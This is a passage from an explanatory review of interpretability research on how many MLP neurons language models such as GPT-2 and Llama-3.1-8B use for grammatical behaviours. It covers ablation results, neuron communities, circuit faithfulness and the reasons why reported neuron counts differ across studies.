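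Another neuron, number 2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mainly where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. Balogh treats its activity as a sign that the layer is using an "exception" path, in which 19 other neurons also tend to take part. Yet setting this neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, by less than 0.1%, and Balogh compares it to a vote counter whose removal wouldn't change the election.

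Even zeroing the whole group of 20 neurons raises perplexity by only 2.1%, or about 0.02 nats per token. Balogh divided them into three groups and zeroed each separately, which changed perplexity by +0.2%, +1.3% and −0.3%. These changes add up to only 1.2%, so each group may partly compensate for the loss of another. The first group produces 54% of the output on the exception path, measured by vector length, but has one of the smallest effects on prediction. A neuron's activity and the size of its output are therefore poor guides to how much the model depends on it.

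The descriptions of these neurons can also make them sound more specific than they are. One of the seven is active on 88.4% of all tokens, though it might interest someone looking for a contrastive neuron because it is described as active on words such as "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause.

#### Do "knowledge neurons" store facts?

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues reported neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, that seemed to store particular facts. They called these "knowledge neurons" and found them with integrated gradients, a method that gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the estimated effect on the answer along the way.

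Balogh applied the method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to the 27 he had already described, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If each neuron stored a particular fact, prompts about Paris and Jupiter should have shared fewer of their highest-scoring neurons.

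Removing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust information that attention has already supplied, often by promoting common function words over the factual answer. The same neurons also appeared for different prompts, which, along with the ablation results, makes it unlikely that the neurons he tested store the facts.

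But this doesn't rule out that other MLP neurons store facts. Earlier MLP layers could supply a fact that attention then carries to the last position, and Balogh acknowledges evidence that middle layers promote correct answers. He also leaves open whether his explanation applies to BERT, which processes text differently.

#### A test on garden-path sentences

We might expect a neuron that is active when the model has difficulty to respond to difficult grammar. Garden-path sentences, for example, at first lead a reader to the wrong analysis. In "After the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle", "the vet" looks like the object of "scratched" until "took" shows that it begins a new clause. Replacing "scratched" with "struggled", which can't take an object, should make the right analysis easier to find.

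Balogh compared 15 pairs of this kind. Neuron 2123 had almost the same average activation in the two versions, 0.102 and 0.105. He concludes that it responds to uncertainty about words but not about sentence structure. The test could detect only a fairly large difference, so the neuron may still respond weakly to uncertainty about structure.

The evidence that the version with a verb like "scratched" was harder for GPT-2 is less clear. The paper reports that it was harder in 10 of the 15 pairs, by a median of 3.1 bits, but the individual results it prints give 8 of 15 and a median of 0.3 bits, which is no clear difference. If these sentences were no harder for the model, they were not a good test of whether the neuron responds to difficulty.

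The study is also limited because it used Wikipedia texts and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. Balogh found no similar structure in the model's other layers. He predicts that larger models will have it in their last layer, but he hasn't tested this.

### Single units that matter greatly

Some individual components have far larger effects than any described so far. The most extreme examples are "super weights", which are single entries in a model's weight matrices. Most of the largest weights are in the matrix that contains the MLP neurons' output vectors, so removing one changes a single number in one neuron's w_out. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set previously identified super weights to zero in five models (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*). Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B, an increase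 in loss of more than 8 nats per token in each.

In five other models, removing weights chosen only for their very large size had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify a critical weight. Critical weights seem to produce extreme activations that the rest of the model depends on. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights were associated with the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples, whatever the text was about.

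Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found similarly critical units in 21 models. They count over 1.1 billion "neurons" in a model with 72 billion parameters, so most of their units can't be MLP neurons in the usual sense. In a 70-billion-parameter model, they disabled three units one after another and asked for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. The second removal lowered the log-odds of "Paris" by about 1.2, and the third by about 12. A researcher who tested only the first unit or two would have missed how much the model depended on the group.

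Neither study explains a specific behaviour, because a model that has lost these components can't write much of anything, including "not X but Y".

Ahmad and colleagues provide a better counterexample. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neuron 11065 in layer 18 has output weights that promote "true" and "yes" and suppress "false". When the researchers gave it the activation it would have had for a matched statement with the opposite answer, the model's combined margin in favour of the correct verdicts fell from 7.78 to 3.67 logits, a loss of 52.7%. In each of three other models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57% of the margin. These are large effects on a specific judgement, from neurons whose output weights fit the task.

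Even so, the margin remained positive, meaning the correct verdict still scored higher on average. The intervention was also stronger than removal, because it replaced evidence for one answer with evidence for the other. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in the neuron's value, setting the neuron to a neutral value would reduce the margin by only about 26%. The task also requires a choice between two kinds of answer at a single position, which makes it easier for one neuron to have a large effect. Writing "not X but Y" takes several choices at different positions, and a neuron that largely determined one of them could have little effect on the others.

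## How many neurons does a grammatical behaviour take?

Researchers who have recently tried to count the neurons behind grammatical behaviours report anywhere from six to more than 5,000. They studied different behaviours, selected neurons in different ways and set different standards for success, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing how it was obtained.

### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

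In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. They call these groups communities. They found the communities first and then examined what each one does, whereas most researchers start from a behaviour and look for the neurons that support it.

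They ran the model on ten million pieces of text and scored every neuron at the last position of each:

score = | activation × gradient |

The gradient is how fast the log-probability of the model's top token changes as the activation rises. For each text, the researchers listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared on these lists together far more often than expected from their individual frequencies. Without this correction, two neurons that were each on half of the lists would seem related just because both were common. The researchers used a standard algorithm to divide the network of links into tightly connected groups, running it at six levels of detail and keeping groups of up to 128 neurons.

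At this stage a community is only a set of neurons that tend to score highly on the same texts. To test whether it affects the predictions, Shilov and colleagues ablated neurons on another ten million texts and measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum of p × ln(p / q) over the whole vocabulary

Here p is a token's probability in the intact model and q its probability after the ablation. If nothing changes, the KL divergence is zero. A community passed on a given text if it met three conditions in some or all of the layers that contain its neurons:

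- Setting the community's neurons to zero gave a KL divergence of at least 0.7, so the community was necessary.
- Setting every MLP neuron in those layers to zero also gave at least 0.7, so the layers mattered.
- Setting every MLP neuron in those layers to zero except the community gave at most 0.2, so the community was sufficient.

In the last two tests they also left alone a few "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than a fifth of all texts.

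"Sufficient" is weaker here than it sounds, because it means only that the community can replace the other MLP neurons in certain layers while attention and all the other layers work normally. The prediction also has to be preserved only roughly. Suppose the top token has a probability of 75% and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. A fall to 44% gives a KL divergence of 0.2, which would still count as preserving the prediction, while a fall to 20% gives 0.7, which would count as disrupting it.

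#### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes the article itself. After "an", one community of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B promotes words that begin with a vowel. Each neuron is in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. When Shilov and colleagues removed all six, the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial".

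They tested the six-neuron community on 8,000 texts that ended in "an", whether or not it had passed on those texts before. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone. The remaining neurons in those layers therefore seem to make the prediction worse once the six are gone.

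On 100 texts where the community passed, the researchers also tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six neurons. They switched off the other MLP neurons in those layers, again except the always-on ones.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| The ones in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| The ones in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Any five of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
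| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 restores most of the prediction by itself, but not enough to meet the 0.2 threshold. The other five neurons restore the prediction equally well without it.

Some communities of neurons are less redundant. In one, seven neurons help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text, and removing one of them raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

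#### What communities do

The communities in the paper vary in size. Two neurons suppress the word "fraction", six promote "each" in "each other", nine determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and 32 close parentheses. Many communities have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, sort 5,281 communities by function. It classed 42.3% as completing common phrases and only 2.9% as grammatical. But the grammatical communities apply widely, and they accounted for 15.3% of the texts that the 5,281 communities explained. The researchers warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad.

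Three of the more detailed labels suggest how a model might handle a construction family:

| Label | Example from the paper | What it might look like for contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific token promoted after a trigger family | "in" after "increase" or "rise" | "but" after "not", "not only" or "not just" |
| Trigger lemma selects its complement | "of", "for" or "to" after "demand" | "but" or "as" after "not", depending on the context |
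| Trigger detector with heterogeneous effect | reacts to "volunteer", with no consistent effect on the next word | reacts to "not", with no consistent effect on the next word |

A community with the first label could cover "not X but Y" and "not only X but also Y", but not members of the contrastive family with a different key word. The family might therefore depend on several communities, divided by key word. The third label is a reason for caution about uneven effects, because a neuron in such a community could affect several contrastive constructions just by responding to "not". Based on a manual review, the researchers expected only about 1.5% of communities to deserve this label.

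None of the paper's worked examples is a contrast, and the method could easily miss one. In the running example, the model gives "but" a probability of 25% after "She plays not the violin". Even if removing a community lowered this to 1%, and the other tokens kept their relative probabilities, the KL divergence would be only 0.60 and the community would fail the necessity test. After "She plays not only the violin", "but" starts at 89%, and a fall to 32% would be enough to pass. The thresholds are therefore easier to meet for words that the model predicts confidently.

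Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the new texts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. In a smaller comparison, communities with shuffled members reached 2.9%, against 9.9% for the real ones, so some of the successes probably don't reflect a meaningful group. The unexplained texts may need more neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant ones. For example, it examines only the last position, so it would miss a neuron that acts earlier in "not X but Y".

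### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

For several years, researchers who traced circuits usually avoided neurons and used the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal vector x from a long list of features:

features = g(W_enc (x − b))

rebuilt x = W_dec · features + b

The function g, often ReLU, sets most features to zero, and the autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately with few active features. The list of features is much longer than x, with eight times as many entries in the autoencoders used for Llama-3.1-8B. The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret.

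*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of such features. In a typical matched pair of test sentences, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 such pairs to choose the circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

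They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and calculated two scores:

faithfulness = (circuit only − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

completeness = (everything except the circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

"Nothing" means that every candidate neuron is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because no useful neurons remain outside it. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with every candidate neuron at its average, 4.6 with only the circuit intact, and 1.2 with everything intact except the circuit. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.90, and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

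#### Why earlier circuits looked larger

Earlier comparisons treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Each entry is a sum over all the layer's neurons, and the entries, unlike the neurons, don't form a privileged basis. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The researchers also changed how they ranked neurons. Integrated gradients, the method Balogh applied to GPT-2 Small, needs several passes through the model and can be noisy. They replaced it with a method called RelP:

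score = (activation in this sentence − activation in the matched sentence) × gradient in a simplified model

The simplified model freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the nonlinear part of each gate at their values for the current sentence. Almost everything left is linear, so a single gradient gives a good estimate of a neuron's effect. The exception is the product of two factors inside a gated neuron. If the factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 12, so RelP halves the gradient at this step. The researchers used the simplified model only to rank neurons and ran all the ablations on the original.

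With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is about as few as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Results were similar for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2 models.

The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons, so a circuit of 200 may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. The researchers left attention intact throughout, as Shilov and colleagues did. The scores depend only on the gap between two verb forms, so a circuit could get a perfect score while making a third word more likely than either. The connections between a small number of neurons can also be complex. When the researchers kept only the strongest connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections for a faithfulness above 80%.

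### Wasserstein neurons and perplexity-matched controls

The neurons in the subject-verb circuits were chosen for their effect on agreement, but *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* selected neurons by a measure unrelated to grammar. It recorded each neuron's pre-activation, which in a gated neuron is the gate's dot product before Swish, over a sample of Wikipedia text. It then measured how far the distribution of these values was from a bell curve, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper calls the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons.

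These neurons tend to respond very differently to similar inputs. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates "for" from "the", often by giving both words negative pre-activations of different sizes. The researchers therefore set every negative pre-activation to zero in the top 1% of neurons in each layer (about 4,600 neurons in total in Llama-3.1-8B) and left the positive ones unchanged.

They tested the models on BLiMP and on TSE, a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs that covers subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and words such as "any" and "ever". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

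| Model | Test | Intact | Wasserstein neurons changed | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B | BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

The last column controls for general damage to the models. Changing the Wasserstein neurons also raised perplexity on ordinary text, and a model that predicts everything worse will probably do worse on grammar too. Changing a random 1% of neurons hardly affected the models, so it is a poor control for this. The researchers instead applied the same change to the neurons with the *smallest* Wasserstein distances, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it had with the Wasserstein neurons. This took 40% of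 the neurons in each layer of Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. Despite the higher perplexity, Llama and Mistral did about as well on the grammar tests as before, or slightly better.

In Llama, the opposite happened on eight tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge. Changing the Wasserstein neurons raised the error rate by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the control. This makes it unlikely that grammar scores are simply the first to fall when a model is damaged. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because its grammar scores fell less and, on some of the other tests, such as two sets of science questions, changing the Wasserstein neurons did more harm than the control.

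The measured effect of these neurons on grammar also varies with the test. Llama's score fell by 29 percentage points on TSE but by fewer than 4 on BLiMP, which covers many more patterns. Changing the neurons in only the first four layers raised the error on words such as "any" and "ever" by 20%. These words often depend on an earlier negation, as contrasts do, but neither benchmark score measures the effect on "not X but Y".

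### Changing the part of speech with 5,228 neurons

Predicting the next word's part of speech is a much broader behaviour than choosing "is" or "are". *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* tested whether disabling neurons in Llama-3-8B would change the part of speech of the predicted word, for example from a verb to a noun.

The researchers began with 2,400 unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus, each of which clearly called for a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For each sentence, they used integrated gradients to find the most influential 5% of neurons in every layer. For each category, they kept the 100 neurons in each layer that came up most often, then removed those whose counts across the four categories were about what chance would produce. About four in five candidates remained, leaving 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

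They then disabled all of these neurons at once and checked 200 test sentences per category:

| Original prediction | Part of speech changed, key neurons disabled | Part of speech changed, random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The difference is large, but random neurons are a weak control here too. Any set of neurons with an equally strong influence on the next word might disrupt the sentence and change the part of speech as a side effect. This could be tested with a perplexity-matched set, or with the candidates that failed the last step of the selection, since they also influence the prediction but showed no clear link to a category.

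The experiment also doesn't show how few neurons would be enough. Perhaps 500 of the 5,228 would have had the same effect, or each category might depend on a different part of the set. In a separate test, a classifier predicted the next word's category correctly in 91% of new sentences, using only which of 97 neurons in the last layer were among the most influential. This shows that a few neurons are enough to identify the category, but not that so few determine it.

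### Units shared across types of agreement

Counting neurons for one pattern at a time doesn't show whether related patterns use the same ones. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined this for the 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP, using seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are single entries of the residual stream after each layer, rather than MLP neurons.

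For each pattern, they compared every unit's activation at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ignoring its sign, and selected the 1% that differed most, which is between 675 and 1,310 units depending on the model. The selection was fairly stable. When they repeated it on two halves of the sentences for a pattern, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.91 in Gemma-3-4B. Mistral-7B lost 12.72 points, and the other four models lost between 3.9 and 5.6.

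Ablation did not reduce performance more on the patterns with the most stable sets of units. This may be because of how the researchers chose the units. At the end of a sentence, a unit can react to an earlier error without having helped the model predict the right word.

Their most relevant result for construction families is that the sets of units for different kinds of agreement overlapped more with each other than with the sets for other kinds of grammar. They compared three kinds of agreement: subject with verb ("the cats sleep"), determiner with noun ("these cats"), and pronoun with antecedent ("Mary saw herself"). On average, patterns from two different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement patterns shared 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammar. Two random 1% samples would share about 1%. The results were similar in Russian and Chinese.

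Patterns in other linguistic groupings shared fewer units. Those that involve quantifiers, for example, had few units in common, although each had a stable set of its own. Even among the different kinds of agreement, most units were not shared. No unit was selected for all 67 patterns. The most widely shared one, in Gemma, was selected for 52.

These units are entries of the residual stream, so they don't have the privileged status of MLP neurons. The result is better evidence that different kinds of agreement use overlapping parts of the model than that any one unit has a grammatical function.

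### Why the counts differ

| Study | Count | What determined the count | Behaviour | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 6 neurons | A search for neurons that matter together | A word with a vowel after "an" | The prediction changes without them and survives with only them, within six layers |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | About 200 neurons | The size at which the circuit nearly matched the model | Singular or plural verb | The gap between two verb forms |
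| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 675 to 1,310 residual-stream units | A fixed 1% | One BLiMP pattern at a time | Lower accuracy than with random units removed |
| *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* | About 4,600 neurons in Llama | A fixed 1% | Whole grammar tests | Lower accuracy than after equal general damage |
| *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* | 5,228 neurons | Cut-offs for influence and significance | Part of speech of the next word | The category changes more often than with random neurons removed |

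Only the two smallest counts come close to measuring how many neurons a behaviour needs. In the other three studies, the researchers chose a cut-off and then tested the resulting set of neurons, as Wilam did for Python constructs. A cut-off of 0.5% would have halved the count, whatever the model was doing.

Even for one behaviour in one model, the number of neurons depends on the standard used to count them. Suppose that a model's neurons add 5 logits to "but" in total. One neuron adds 1 logit, ten add 0.2 each, and 200 add 0.01each. The strongest neuron alone has a clearly measurable effect, but it takes the strongest nine to reach half of the total and the strongest 161 to reach 90%. Researchers could report any of these three counts as the number of neurons that promote "but".

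The number of neurons also depends on how broad the behaviour is. After "an", the model only has to favour words that start with a vowel sound, and six neurons can do that with help from attention and the other layers. A benchmark such as BLiMP combines dozens of patterns that may have few neurons in common. The contrastive family is between these in breadth. Each key word might depend on a small group of neurons, but the family would need all of the groups, as well as the neurons that lead the model to begin a contrast.

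### Did any study find one neuron sufficient?

None of these studies found a single neuron that was sufficient for a grammatical behaviour. The layer-14 neuron in the "an" community came closest. With the other five neurons switched off, the KL divergence was 0.68, far below the 4.56 with all six off but still more than three times the limit for sufficiency. The last three studies in the table ablated neurons or units only in large sets, so their results don't show whether one member of a set would have been enough.

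Outside grammar, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a neuron with an unusually strong effect in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron promotes state capitals. The researchers asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most questions, this scaling could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

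This neuron has a clear function and a large effect, but it isn't enough on its own to produce the answer. Other neurons have to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin, and the circuit for this question had 257 neurons.
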